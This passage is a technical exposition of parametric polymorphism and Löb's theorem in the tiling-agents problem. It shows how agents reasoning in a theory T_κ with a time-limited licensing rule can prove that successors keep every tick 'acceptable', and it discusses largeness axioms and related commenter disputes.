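To apply Löb's theorem to φ, we would need the part in parentheses without the condition. T_κ cannot remove the condition because it does not prove κ > 0, which is false at 0. (Adding κ > 0 as an axiom would produce a new theory, while the □ in (9) would still refer to the old one.)

The proof of Löb's theorem takes a sentence B equivalent to □⌜B⌝ → φ and derives □⌜B⌝ → □⌜φ⌝ from general facts about provability. These steps all work in T_κ. The proof then uses □⌜φ⌝ → φ to conclude □⌜B⌝ → φ, and hence B. T_κ has only (9) to use at this step, so the argument yields "if κ > 0, then B".

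At this point the original proof moves from B to □⌜B⌝, because whenever T_κ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Here T_κ has proved only that if κ > 0, then B, so it can conclude only that this conditional is provable, □⌜if κ > 0, then B⌝. Getting □⌜B⌝ from this would require □⌜κ > 0⌝, which is false, so the derivation stops here.

An obvious next attempt is to make the condition part of the formula. Let ψ be the sentence "if κ > 0, then φ", with φ still κ-free. If T_κ proved □⌜ψ⌝ → ψ, Löb's theorem would yield ψ. The schema for ψ is:

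If κ > 0 and □⌜ψ⌝, then (if κ−1 > 0, then φ).

κ−1 > 0 means κ > 1, so from □⌜ψ⌝ the schema yields φ only when κ > 1, whereas ψ requires φ whenever κ > 0.

| Value of κ | What ψ requires | What the schema yields from □⌜ψ⌝ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | φ | nothing |
| 2 or more | φ | φ |

This argument does not establish □⌜ψ⌝ → ψ because it does not cover the case κ = 1. The same example comes up in the discussion under *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, with "1+2 = 8" as φ. A commenter suspected that the axioms would prove this false equation, and Fallenstein pointed out that the relevant axiom only concludes "if K−1 > 0, then 1+2 = 8".

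No derivation in T_κ can supply the missing case when φ is false. If φ is "1+2 = 8", then ψ is "if κ > 0, then 1+2 = 8". If T_κ proved □⌜ψ⌝ → ψ, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ψ. But ψ is false when κ = 1, and every theorem of T_κ is true when κ = 1. A higher threshold doesn't help, because if "if κ > 5, then φ" is provable, the schema yields φ only when κ > 6, and the case κ = 6 is missing.

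Another commenter suggested canceling the loss in advance, by writing κ+1 for κ in a sentence before applying the schema. Let χ be any sentence, and let χ⁺ be χ with κ+1 in place of κ. When the schema replaces κ with κ−1 in χ⁺, the two changes do cancel, since (κ−1)+1 is κ. The result is:

If κ > 0 and □⌜χ⁺⌝, then χ.

But the premise is now that T_κ proves χ⁺, and T_κ may prove χ without proving χ⁺. For example, with "0 = 1" for φ, (9) amounts to "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent", so T_κ proves this sentence. Replacing κ with κ+1 gives "if κ+1 > 0, then T_κ is consistent", which is equivalent to "T_κ is consistent" because κ+1 is always greater than 0. Both sentences are true at every n, but T_κ does not prove the second, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

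### A model in which T "proves" a contradiction

T does not prove its own consistency, so it has a model M in which the sentence "T proves 0 = 1" is true. We can test the soundness result by asking which values κ can have in M.

Every proof in T is also a proof in T_κ, because T_κ has all the axioms of T. T can prove this, just as PA can prove the corresponding fact about its own extensions, which Ang's *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency* uses for a similar purpose. So "T_κ proves 0 = 1" is also true in M. One instance of the schema is "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false in M, as in every model of T, this instance can be true in M only if κ is 0. M is therefore a model of T_κ when κ is 0 and for no other value.

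In M, κ cannot be 1, although 1 is a standard number, so the induction fails at its first step, from 0 to 1. The axioms are true in M when κ is 0, and so is the statement "T_κ proves 0 = 1". There is no actual proof of 0 = 1, because it would make 0 = 1 true in M.

In a short post on the case where T is PA, *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) explains that M's alleged proof of 0 = 1 is too long to be a real proof and also uses "axioms" that are not axioms of PA. PA can prove the consistency of any finite collection of its own axioms, a result due to Andrzej Mostowski, so the collection of "axioms" used in the alleged proof must have a nonstandard code. Such a collection includes at least one nonstandard number, and no nonstandard number codes a real axiom. Pruss remarks that these items are not even formulas, since they would have to be infinitely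 long. All the real axioms of PA are true in M, but the alleged proof also uses these other items, so the second step of the soundness proof does not apply to it.

The missing case κ = 1 in the attempted Löb derivation also corresponds to a model. Let φ be "0 = 1", so ψ amounts to "κ = 0". We have seen that T_κ does not prove □⌜ψ⌝ → ψ for a false φ. By the completeness theorem, T_κ therefore has a model in which "T_κ proves κ = 0" is true but κ is not 0. By the schema, κ−1 is 0 in this model, so κ is 1. The statement that T_κ is consistent holds in this model, since κ > 0 there, yet the model also contains an alleged proof of κ = 0, which is false there.

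Extra elements alone do not cause these failures. For a fixed formula φ, we can replace κ in (7) with a variable k and put "for every k" in front. The result is a single sentence in the language of T, and the soundness proof shows it is true of the standard numbers. Some nonstandard models satisfy exactly the same sentences as the standard numbers, so in those models the axioms of T_κ hold for every value of κ, including nonstandard ones. M is not such a model, because "T is consistent" is true of the standard numbers and false in M. So the axioms of T_κ hold for every κ in the standard model, but not for every κ in every model of T.

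The base theory T also has to be sound. Suppose T is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). Then T and T_κ are both consistent, but T_κ proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that T_κ does too. By the schema, T_κ therefore proves κ = 0. Every program is safe for zero steps, so T_κ proves of every program that it is safe for κ steps. If the program A searched for proofs in this T_κ, it would double down on a program that self-destructs in the next round.

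## How agents that act over time license their successors

Fallenstein worried that the proof for Quirrell's game depended too much on the game's rounds, which an agent in the world does not have. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff count time instead. In their version, one rule covers everything the agent might do, including building a successor, which is no longer a special kind of move.

### A licensing rule with a time limit

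The original licensing rule fails if we only replace T with T_κ. That rule lets the successor perform an action c only after it proves "c leads to G or ∅". κ does not occur in this sentence, so by (9) the parent can infer only that if κ > 0, then c leads to G or ∅. The parent's own rule requires the conclusion without the condition, so the parent may not build the successor. Adding the condition to the rule also fails, because the schema then leaves out the case κ = 1, as it did for the sentence "if κ > 0, then φ".

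The agents need a sentence that asks for very little when κ is 0 and for slightly more each time κ goes up by one. "Safe for K steps" was such a sentence in the game. The new rule gets the same effect from a time limit:

(10) The agent performs b at time t only after finding a proof in T_κ that, if it performs b at t, then "∅ or G" holds at every time up to t+κ.

Here t is a definite number, while κ remains a symbol. An agent that considers acting at time 10 can look for a proof about "every time up to 10+κ" without knowing the value of κ.

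Many ordinary actions are no harder to license than before. If T proves that an action leaves "∅ or G" true at all times, then T_κ proves this too, which covers the times up to t+κ. But an agent that can prove only that nothing will go wrong for the next hundred units of time is not allowed to act, because T_κ does not rule out that κ is 101.

The parent's proof relies on four assumptions about the world:

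- Time passes in discrete ticks, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- If the parent builds a successor at tick t, the successor cannot act before tick t+1.
- The default ∅ holds until someone acts on the world. Building a successor does not disturb it, although the successor's own actions may.
- The goal can be checked tick by tick. Whether ∅ or G holds at a given tick depends only on what has happened by then.

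For example, suppose the agents operate the gates of a reservoir. The condition ∅ holds at a tick if nobody has moved the gates so far, and G holds if the water has never risen above the top of the dam. A tick is acceptable if ∅ or G holds at it. Fallenstein and Soares give another example of a condition that refers only to a finite stretch of time: "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world".

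For convenience, each agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model acts only once. Its action determines both what the agent does to its surroundings and which program runs next. An agent that leaves its code unchanged has in effect chosen a successor with the same code. A machine that runs for years is therefore a long chain of agents, each of which has to license the next.

### The parent's proof

At tick t, the parent considers building a successor that also follows rule (10). The parent has to prove in T_κ that if it builds the successor, every tick up to t+κ is acceptable. The proof goes as follows:

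1. From the successor's source code, the parent proves that if the successor performs an action c at a tick v, then T_κ proves the sentence "if the successor performs c at v, then every tick up to v+κ is acceptable". This holds for every c and every v.
2. The schema (7) applies to this sentence, with a single number x coding the pair of c and v. It follows that if κ > 0 and the successor performs c at v, then every tick up to v+κ−1 is acceptable.
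3. Suppose κ = 0. The parent then has to show only that every tick up to t is acceptable. The successor cannot act before t+1, so ∅ still holds at all these ticks.
4. Suppose κ > 0 and the successor acts at some tick v. By step 2, every tick up to v+κ−1 is acceptable. Since v is at least t+1, v+κ−1 is at least t+κ, which is as far as the parent needs.
5. Suppose κ > 0 and the successor never acts. Then ∅ holds at every tick, including those up to t+κ.
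6. In every case, all ticks up to t+κ are acceptable, so the parent may build the successor.

Step 2 replaces κ with κ−1 only in the time limit. κ also appears in the successor's program, but only inside code numbers, so the sentence is still about the same successor doing the same thing at the same tick.

As in Quirrell's game, the schema takes away one step of safety. Here the delay before the successor can act restores it. The parent need not know which action the successor will choose, or when, because steps 1 and 2 cover all actions and all ticks.

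The same proof covers a parent that moves the gates itself and then leaves a successor in charge. This parent cannot rely on an untouched default in steps 3 and 5, so it must prove separately that the gates' new position is harmless for as long as the successor does nothing. Step 4 then works as before.

Suppose κ is 3 and the parent builds the successor at tick 10. The parent has to show that every tick up to 13 is acceptable. The successor can act at tick 11 at the earliest, and to do so it must first have proved that every tick up to 11+κ is acceptable. With κ = 3, that would cover the ticks up to 14, but the parent may not rely on the sentence with κ = 3. It can use the schema's sentence with κ = 2, which covers the ticks up to 13, as required. If the successor waits until tick 20, the same reasoning covers the ticks up to 22, which is more than the parent needs.

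### Three generations

Suppose that an agent A₁ builds A₂ at tick 10, A₂ builds A₃ at tick 11, and A₃ opens one of the gates at tick 12. All three use the theory T_κ and rule (10). Before acting, each has proved a sentence about its own action:

| Agent | Action | Every tick is acceptable up to | With κ = 3 | Value of κ that A₁'s claim relies on | Last tick covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | builds A₂ at tick 10 | 10+κ | 13 | 3 | 13 |
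| A₂ | builds A₃ at tick 11 | 11+κ | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| A₃ | opens a gate at tick 12 | 12+κ | 15 | 1 | 13 |

The last two columns show why A₁'s sentence is true when κ is 3. A₁ relies on what A₂ has proved, but with κ lowered to 2. A₂'s proof relies on what A₃ has proved, with κ lowered to 1. With each generation, the clock goes forward by one tick and κ goes down by one, so the last tick covered is always 13.

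If A₃ built a fourth agent instead of opening the gate, and this agent built a fifth at tick 13, κ would be down to 0 and the schema would guarantee nothing about the fifth agent. This would not affect A₁'s sentence, because the fifth agent cannot act before tick 14, and the sentence, with κ = 3, does not cover tick 14.

This countdown takes place only in our explanation of why one sentence is true for one value of κ, unlike the countdown from T+3 to T. If we explain why the same sentence is true for κ = 50, the countdown starts at 50. A₁, A₂ and A₃ contain no counter, and an agent at tick 14 can license a copy of itself by the same proof that A₁ used at tick 10. In the discussion under Kosoy's post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares stresses that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so it never reaches a tick where it finds that κ has run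 out.

A₁ does not go through the table either. Its proof mentions A₂ and the schema, and would be the same if A₂ had a thousand generations of descendants.

### From κ ticks to every tick

A₁ has proved that if it builds A₂ at tick 10, every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable. But people who live near the reservoir will want to know whether the dam is safe at a specific tick, such as 1,000, rather than up to a tick that depends on κ.

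We can answer them by choosing a different value of κ. The soundness proof showed that every theorem of T_κ is true for every ordinary value of κ, so A₁'s sentence is true when κ is 990, where it means that every tick up to 1,000 is acceptable. For tick 1,000,000 we take κ to be 999,990, and for any later tick n we take κ to be n−10, which is an ordinary number whenever n is. This argument covers every finite tick, so if A₁ builds A₂, every tick is acceptable.

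A₁ had to find only one proof for this. We do not give it a value of κ when we switch it on, so we have no value to replace after the first thousand ticks.

The rule's time limit does not let an agent cause harm after the limit, because T_κ does not prove any upper bound on κ. Suppose A₁ could move the gates at tick 10 in a way that slowly undermines the dam, so that it bursts at tick 1,000. To license this action, A₁ would have to prove that every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable. That is true when κ is 989 or less but false when κ is 990, so T_κ does not prove it and A₁ may not perform the action.

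Fallenstein had used the same approach in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, with rounds instead of ticks, and remarked that we could also formalize it in a stronger theory.

### Why the agent cannot make the same argument

It seems odd that A₁ cannot reach a conclusion that takes us a few lines. What it can prove about tick 1,000 is this:

(11) If A₁ builds A₂ at tick 10 and κ ≥ 990, then tick 1,000 is acceptable.

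To drop the condition on κ, A₁ would have to replace κ with 990, as we did. Logic allows this if a proof uses no axioms about κ, because whatever it proves about κ then holds for every number. A proof in T that the dam will hold forever would be of this kind. But A₁'s proof uses the schema in step 2, and the schema is a set of axioms about κ.

A₁ could replace κ with 990 throughout the proof if it could first prove the schema for all numbers:

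For every k, if k > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with k−1 in place of κ.

All these sentences are true of the ordinary numbers, but T_κ does not prove all of them. When φ is "0 = 1" and k is 1, the sentence amounts to "T_κ is consistent", which T_κ cannot prove.

With these sentences as further axioms, A₁ could prove that tick 1,000 is acceptable. But A₁ would then have a stronger theory than A₂, because the added sentences concern proofs in the original T_κ. If A₂ had the stronger theory too, A₁ would have no way to trust it. Each successor would therefore again have to be weaker than its parent.

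Rule (10) avoids the problem because it does not require A₁ to draw the conclusion. Soares explains in the same discussion that under this rule, as far as the agent can prove, a successor may turn out to be inconsistent after κ steps. The agent builds the successor anyway because its goal covers only the first κ steps.

### A successor that acts within the same tick

The proof depends on the assumption that a successor needs at least one tick to get started. Suppose the successor could act at tick 10, the same tick at which the parent builds it. With κ = 3, the schema then guarantees only that every tick up to 10+3−1 = 12 is acceptable, but the parent must show that tick 13 is acceptable too. The proof also fails when κ = 0. The parent then has to show that tick 10 is acceptable, but the successor may already have moved the gates by that tick, and the schema provides no information about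 the successor's proofs.

A cleverer proof would not repair this, because the parent would now have to infer that an action is safe up to tick 10+κ from the fact that T_κ proves exactly that. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that T_κ already proves safe without reference to the successor's proofs.

In practice one can choose shorter ticks. If no machine can start up and act in less than a microsecond, a tick of one microsecond satisfies the assumption, and the rest of the proof stays the same. This works as long as there is some fixed limit on speed. If instead the first agent took one second to build its successor, the second half a second, the third a quarter, and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into two seconds, and some agents would act within the same tick as their parents however short the ticks were. Counting generations instead of seconds would repair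 the parent's proof, but we would then learn only that the world is acceptable after any finite number of generations, all of which in this example come before the two seconds are up.

### Goals that have no deadline

Soares notes that this method requires slicing the goal into individual time steps. "The water never rises above the top of the dam" is easy to slice, because the water has to stay below the top at tick 0, at tick 1, and so on. "The button gets pressed eventually", the goal in the procrastination paradox, is harder to slice. There are at least three ways to fit it into rule (10), but none does what we want.

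We could call a tick acceptable if nobody has acted yet or someone has pressed the button by then. The parent's proof then works, and our argument from outside shows that every tick is acceptable. But every tick is also acceptable if all the agents wait forever. The goal has not permanently failed at any tick, since someone might still press the button at the next one.

We could instead drop the default and have each agent prove outright that someone will press the button at some time. This statement does not contain κ, so if κ > 0, the parent can infer it from the successor's proof. If κ = 0, the schema does not allow that inference, and the parent would have to prove the statement another way, for instance by predicting what the successor will do, which it generally cannot.

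The third way is to use κ as a deadline and require a proof that someone presses the button by tick t+κ. This nearly works. If the successor acts at tick 11 and has proved that someone presses the button by tick 11+κ, the schema lets the parent conclude that someone presses it by 11+κ−1, which is 10+κ. But when κ is 0, that deadline is tick 10, before the successor can act, so the parent has to press the button itself to get a license.

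This third attempt shows that our argument from outside requires a goal that becomes a stronger claim as κ grows. "Every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable" is such a goal, so we learn more by reading it with larger values of κ. "Someone presses the button by tick 10+κ" becomes weaker as κ grows, so it is strongest at κ = 0 and larger values add nothing.

Kosoy describes in general terms which goals avoid the problem for a variant of the method. A goal qualifies if every infinite sequence of actions that fails to achieve it has a finite initial part that already makes failure certain. In Kosoy's example, each action is a number. The agents should output 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on (m²+1 at step m, starting from step 0), and if they ever depart from this list, the first departure must be a 0, which serves as the harmless default. A sequence that begins 1, 2, 5, 7 fails at the fourth action, and no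 later action can repair it. A sequence that begins 1, 2, 5, 0 succeeds whatever follows. The goal "a 0 appears somewhere" does not qualify, because any finite sequence can still succeed if a 0 is added.

Some goals that concern the whole future can be rewritten to meet it. Fallenstein and Soares do this for an agent that wants at least as much total utility as its fallback policy would give, in connection with another method of trusting successors. Each tick yields a utility between 0 and 1, and later ticks count for less, with weights whose sum is finite. The agent's claim is then equivalent to this one:

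For any two ticks m and n, the new plan's weighted utility up to m, plus all the weight remaining after m, is at least the fallback's weighted utility up to n.

The remaining weight is the most the plan could still earn. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the fallback would earn 0.6 in total. A plan that earns nothing in the first two ticks can earn at most 1/4, so it has already failed. A smaller shortfall takes longer to show, but it always shows at some finite tick.

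This gives one way to deal with the button. If the fallback is to press it now and the utility depends on whether someone has pressed it, then waiting forever yields no utility, and after finitely many ticks it is too late to catch up. However, the agent now cares how soon the button gets pressed, which was not part of the original goal.

A goal with a fixed deadline, such as "someone presses the button by tick 500", also meets Kosoy's condition. The default has to change, because doing nothing is no longer harmless once tick 500 arrives. One could design the successor to press the button at tick 500 if it has found no other action by then. Soares mentions Fallenstein's more powerful version of parametric polymorphism, based on infinite ordinals, in which an agent can aim to do something eventually and put off choosing a deadline for a while. Soares says some goals remain difficult to express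 even in that version.

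## What T_κ can prove, and what happens when it is told that κ is large

The agents in the last section all reason in T_κ, so they never lose strength from one generation to the next. But the axioms of T_κ have to be true even when κ is 0, which limits how strong they can be. The stronger theories in the hierarchy T+n don't have the symbol κ, so we compare them with T_κ by looking at which κ-free sentences each can prove.

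### What a value for κ adds

Suppose we give T_κ one more axiom, which fixes the value of κ. The result is a familiar theory:

(12) For every ordinary number n, T_κ with the axiom κ = n proves the same κ-free sentences as T+n.

To see this, let T_κ[n] be the theory we get by replacing κ with the numeral for n in the axioms of T_κ, except inside quotations. T_κ[n] proves the same κ-free sentences as T_κ with κ = n, so we only need to compare T_κ[n] with T+n.

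For n = 0, every instance of the schema begins with the false condition 0 > 0. T_κ[0] therefore adds nothing to T, which is level 0 of the hierarchy. Now suppose that T_κ[n] and T+n prove the same sentences. The same is then true one level up, because each theory proves the axioms of the other:

- **T+(n+1) proves the axioms of T_κ[n+1].** Such an axiom states that if T_κ proves φ(x̄), then φ(x) holds with n in place of κ. Take a proof of φ(x̄) in T_κ and write n for κ throughout. This gives a proof in T_κ[n], so T+n proves the resulting sentence too. T+(n+1) contains the soundness schema for T+n and can infer that the sentence holds.
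- **T_κ[n+1] proves the axioms of T+(n+1).** Such an axiom states, for a κ-free φ, that if T+n proves φ(x̄), then φ(x). If T+n proves φ(x̄), then T_κ proves the conditional "if κ = n, then φ(x̄)". When κ is n+1, the schema turns this into "if n = n, then φ(x)", which is just φ(x).

All of this is reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which T can carry out itself, as the argument requires at each new level.

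One short axiom can lift a theory by a thousand levels. A commenter on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* did not see how adding K = 3 could make a theory equal to PA(3). Fallenstein answered that this much is trivial to arrange, by taking as axioms all the sentences "if K = 3, then A", where A is an axiom of PA(3). These sentences are of little use until someone adds K = 3, which lets the theory prove every axiom of PA(3).

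T_κ does something similar for every n at once. Whenever T+n proves a κ-free sentence φ, T_κ proves "if κ = n, then φ". It even proves the stronger conditional

(13) If κ ≥ n, then φ.

The argument is the same as in the second bullet, with "κ ≥ n" in place of "κ = n". The schema turns "κ ≥ n" into "κ−1 ≥ n", which means κ ≥ n+1, so the lower bound on κ rises by one with each level of the hierarchy.

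### T_κ on its own

Without an axiom about the size of κ, T_κ cannot prove the antecedents of these conditionals. If T_κ proves a κ-free sentence, we can replace κ with 0 throughout the proof and get a proof in T. So T_κ is a conservative extension of T. Fallenstein states the PA case in the discussion under *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, saying that PPT proves a sentence without K exactly when PA does.

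A few sentences show where the limits are:

| Sentence | Does T_κ prove it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| κ > 0 | No | It is false when κ is 0 |
| T is consistent | No | It is κ-free, and T does not prove it |
| If κ > 0, then T is consistent | Yes | The schema for "0 = 1" gives it |
| If κ > 0, then T+1 is consistent | No | With κ = 1, T+1 would prove its own consistency |
| If κ > 1, then T+1 is consistent | Yes | T+2 proves that T+1 is consistent, so (13) applies |

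An agent that follows rule (10) does not need κ-free conclusions, because it only has to prove a statement about every tick up to t+κ before it acts. The earlier machine that floods the building if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA is an example. An agent with PA+1 could switch it on, but an agent with PA could not. Let T be PA, and suppose an agent with T_κ is considering whether to switch the machine on at tick t. If κ > 0, PA is consistent and the machine never floods anything. If κ = 0, the agent only has to show that the ticks up to t are acceptable, and the machine has had no time to find a proof by then. Every tick up to t+κ is acceptable in both cases, so the agent and all its successors may switch the machine on.

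This works for higher levels as well. Suppose T+n proves that an action keeps every tick acceptable. By (13), T_κ proves that the action does so if κ ≥ n. For smaller κ, the agent only has to check the ticks up to t+n−1, which it can do one by one, provided that a finite calculation can settle whether a given tick is acceptable. Under that condition, T_κ licenses every action that any T+n proves will keep every tick acceptable.

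The weakness does matter when an agent needs a κ-free conclusion and no finite check can cover the case κ = 0. One example is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences reach zero from any starting number. For T = PA, T_κ proves the theorem only on the condition that κ > 0. So if an agent plans to let a visitor choose the starting number and to press a button once the sequence ends, it cannot prove that the button will always be pressed.

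### PA_K, one level higher

Fallenstein's first theory, PA_K, is slightly stronger than T_κ. Its schema states that whatever PA(K) proves is true, without requiring K > 0. Since PA(K) includes PA whatever K is, the schema asserts the soundness of PA even when K is 0. PA_K therefore proves outright everything that PA(1) proves, including the consistency of PA.

PA_K is conservative over PA(1) for K-free sentences, as Fallenstein notes at the end of the post, since substituting 0 for K turns a proof in PA_K into a proof in PA(1). (The post substitutes 1, but by its own rule the value that leads to PA(1) is 0.) With the axiom K = n, PA_K has the strength of PA(n+1), whereas T_κ with κ = n has the strength of T+n.

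Fallenstein thought another schema was more natural: "if K > 0 and PA(K−1) proves C, then C". It is conservative over PA itself and matches T_κ level for level. The post uses the stronger schema only because it made the proof about Quirrell's game easier to write.

### Adding the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2, ...

A proof in PA_K has to work for every value of K, including the smallest, so the theory is "rather weak", in Fallenstein's words. The post suggests adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on without end, so that a sentence is provable if it can be proved for all values of K from some point on. Logicians use the same trick to show that arithmetic has nonstandard models.

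The corresponding axioms for T_κ are

(14) κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2, ...

with one axiom for each ordinary number. Call them the largeness axioms. The schema stays as it was, so □ still means provability in plain T_κ.

These axioms are consistent with T_κ, even though no number is larger than all the others, because a proof is finite. A proof of 0 = 1 from T_κ and the largeness axioms would use only finitely many largeness axioms, the largest being, say, κ > m. If κ is m+1, every largeness axiom in the proof is true, and so are all the axioms of T_κ, by the soundness proof. Then 0 = 1 would also be true, which it is not. This is an application of the compactness theorem, by which a set of axioms is consistent if every finite part of it is.

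This argument requires T to be sound, whereas plain T_κ is consistent whenever T is. For example, if T is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), then T_κ proves κ = 0, which contradicts the first largeness axiom.

If T_κ with the largeness axioms is consistent, it has models, but κ is nonstandard in all of them. It cannot be an ordinary number such as 5, because κ > 5 is an axiom, and there is a similar axiom for every other ordinary number. Without these axioms, T_κ is true for every ordinary value of κ.

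A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula φ(x), it proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every ordinary number, but also proves that φ(x) fails for some x. T_κ with the largeness axioms is ω-inconsistent, with "κ > x" as the formula. It proves κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on, but it also proves that κ > x fails when x is κ, since no number is greater than itself. These theorems do not contradict each other, because no proof can combine infinitely many separate theorems into one general statement. If we replaced the list (14) with the single axiom "for every x, κ > x", the theory would prove κ > κ. Soares makes this point about a similar proposal in the discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*.

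An ω-inconsistent theory sounds like a bad guide to action, and some are. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is another example, and it proves a false sentence of arithmetic. The largeness axioms do no such damage:

(15) The κ-free theorems of T_κ with the largeness axioms are exactly the theorems of all the theories T+n taken together.

Suppose we add to T_κ the axiom κ > n for every natural number n. If T+n proves φ, then T_κ proves "if κ ≥ n, then φ", so the extended theory proves φ. Conversely, suppose the extended theory proves a κ-free sentence φ, and the largest added axiom in the proof is κ > m. Replacing κ with m+1 throughout gives a proof in T_κ[m+1], so T+(m+1) proves φ. The extended theory therefore has the strength of T+ω. Since every T+n is sound, all the extended theory's κ-free theorems are true, even though no natural number κ satisfies all the added axioms.

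A theorem that does contain κ is true for all ordinary values of κ above some number m, by the same substitution. This is enough to keep an agent safe. If the agent proves that every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable, then this is true for arbitrarily large κ, so every tick is acceptable.

The largeness axioms would help an agent in two places where plain T_κ was too weak. In plain T_κ, A₁ could prove only that if it builds A₂ and κ ≥ 990, then tick 1,000 is acceptable. With κ > 989 as an axiom, A₁ can drop the condition on κ, and the same works for any other definite tick. A₁ could also use tick 10+κ as a deadline for pressing the button. Under plain T_κ it had to press at once, but with the largeness axioms it can set a timer for tick 500. The proof for any plan A₁ licenses uses the axioms only up to some κ > m, so someone does press the button by tick 10+m+1.

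### Which theory the schema quotes

Everything so far depends on leaving the schema alone. When the theory gets new axioms, one could also let □ refer to the new theory, so that it again describes its own proofs. Let U be the theory with the axioms of T, all the largeness axioms, and for every formula φ(x):

For all x, if κ > 0 and U proves φ(x̄), then φ(x) holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

The diagonal lemma provides such a theory, just as it provides T_κ. But κ > 0 is now an axiom, so the condition is always satisfied. For "0 = 1", which does not contain κ, the schema reduces to

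(16) □_U⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1.

By Löb's theorem, U proves 0 = 1. The single axiom κ > 0 would have been enough for this.

With all the largeness axioms, there is an even shorter proof of the contradiction that doesn't use Löb's theorem. For every number x, the sentence "κ > x̄" is an axiom of U, and U can prove this general fact about its own axioms. Applying the schema to the formula "κ > x" then gives κ−1 > x for every x. Since κ is itself a number, we can take x = κ and get κ−1 > κ, which is a contradiction.

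Plain T_κ does not prove κ > x for any x, so in the consistent version the schema has nothing of the kind to work on:

| | The schema quotes plain T_κ | The schema quotes the enlarged theory |
|---|---|---|
| For "0 = 1" it yields | T_κ is consistent | The enlarged theory is itself consistent |
| Result | Consistent, with the strength of T+ω | Inconsistent |

The compactness argument does not work for U, because it requires the schema to be true for some ordinary number κ, and for U it is true for none. For example, U proves κ > 5, so the schema requires κ−1 > 5, which is false when κ = 6. This problem does not arise for T_κ, because its theorems are true at every ordinary value of κ.

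Fallenstein makes the same distinction for a single value in the discussion under *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. Adding K = 12 to PPT gives a new sound system that proves the old one consistent.

### The dispute over K > 10

In 2012 the commenter vi21maobk9vp suspected that axioms such as K > 10 were fatal to PA_K. The reasoning under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* went roughly like this:

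1. PA_K proves that if K > 0, then PA(1) is consistent.
2. PA_K proves that if PA_K proves 0 = 1, then so does PA(1).
3. Therefore PA_K proves that if K > 0, then PA_K is consistent.

If PA_K also includes the axiom K > 10, it seems to prove its own consistency, and the commenter concluded that "we have a huge problem here."

The three steps are correct for PA_K without the added axiom K > 10. PA_K with K > 10 does prove that plain PA_K is consistent, which is harmless. A contradiction would require it to prove its own consistency, and step 2 fails for this theory. Step 2 replaces K with 0, which would turn the new axiom into 0 > 10. The smallest value that makes the axiom true is 11, and replacing K with 11 leads to PA(12). The corrected step is therefore that if PA_K with K > 10 proves 0 = 1, then so does PA(12). Step 1 would then have to prove that PA(12) is consistent, but from K > 10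 the theory can infer only that PA(11) is consistent. Replacing 10 with a larger number raises both levels equally, so the theory is still one level short.

With the whole list of axioms, no single value of K works for every proof. Fallenstein replied to the commenter that step 2 must be weakened: if the enlarged theory proves a sentence, then for some m, every level from m on proves that sentence with the appropriate number in place of K. A proof of 0 = 1 would therefore lead to a contradiction in some PA(m). The enlarged theory cannot rule out such a contradiction, because it proves the consistency of each level separately but does not prove the general statement that all levels are consistent.

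The suspicion would have been right about a theory that quotes itself, such as U, but the schema of PA_K in Fallenstein's proposal quotes only PA(K). Fallenstein still added a warning to the post, with a link to the exchange, because readers could easily take the proposal to be contradictory. The reply also left open whether an agent that used the enlarged theory would still accept itself.

### Why the agents cannot pass the largeness axioms on

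Suppose every agent follows rule (10) but searches for its proofs in T_κ with the largeness axioms. We can try to repeat the licensing proof. At tick t, the parent considers building a successor of the same design and has to prove that every tick up to t+κ is acceptable.

From the successor's source code, the parent can prove that the successor performs an action c at tick v only after finding a proof that every tick up to v+κ is acceptable. In the original argument the parent applied the schema at this point. But the schema covers proofs in plain T_κ, and the successor may have used largeness axioms. The parent can at least reason that there were finitely many of them and that the largest implies the rest. So for some m, plain T_κ proves:

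If κ > m, and the successor performs c at v, then every tick up to v+κ is acceptable.

The schema applies to this sentence, with one number coding c, v and m. It replaces κ with κ−1, so the parent obtains:

(17) For some m, if κ > m+1 and the successor performs c at v, then every tick up to v+κ−1 is acceptable.

The parent needs the last part, since v is at least t+1, but first it has to prove κ > m+1. It has infinitely many separate axioms, one for each specific number, so if m were 40, it could use the axiom κ > 41. But the parent has not seen the successor's proof, so it knows m only as "some number", and none of these axioms covers that case. It would need the axiom "for every m, κ > m+1", which would make its theory inconsistent.

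We can see from outside that m is a standard number, because the successor finds an actual proof. The parent's theory cannot express this. Some of its models contain alleged proofs that use "κ > m" for a nonstandard m as large as κ, and then κ > m+1 is false. Soares expected this kind of trouble in the variant where the agents instead consult an oracle about κ, and asked how a parent could trust its child's source of such assumptions.

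Putting a cap on m lets the parent finish its proof, but only if each successor has a lower cap than its parent. Suppose the successor may use κ > 0, κ > 1 and so on only up to κ > M, for some definite number M written into its code. Then m is at most M, and the parent can finish its proof with the axiom κ > M+1, which the successor may not use. If the parent had the same cap M, the proof would leave out the case κ = M+1. The successor would face the same difficulty when it built an agent of its own.

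With a first cap of 7, the line looks like this:

| Agent | Largest axiom it may use | Strength for κ-free sentences |
|---|---|---|
| First | κ > 7 | T+8 |
| Second | κ > 6 | T+7 |
| Third | κ > 5 | T+6 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Eighth | κ > 0 | T+1 |
| Ninth and all later agents | none | T |

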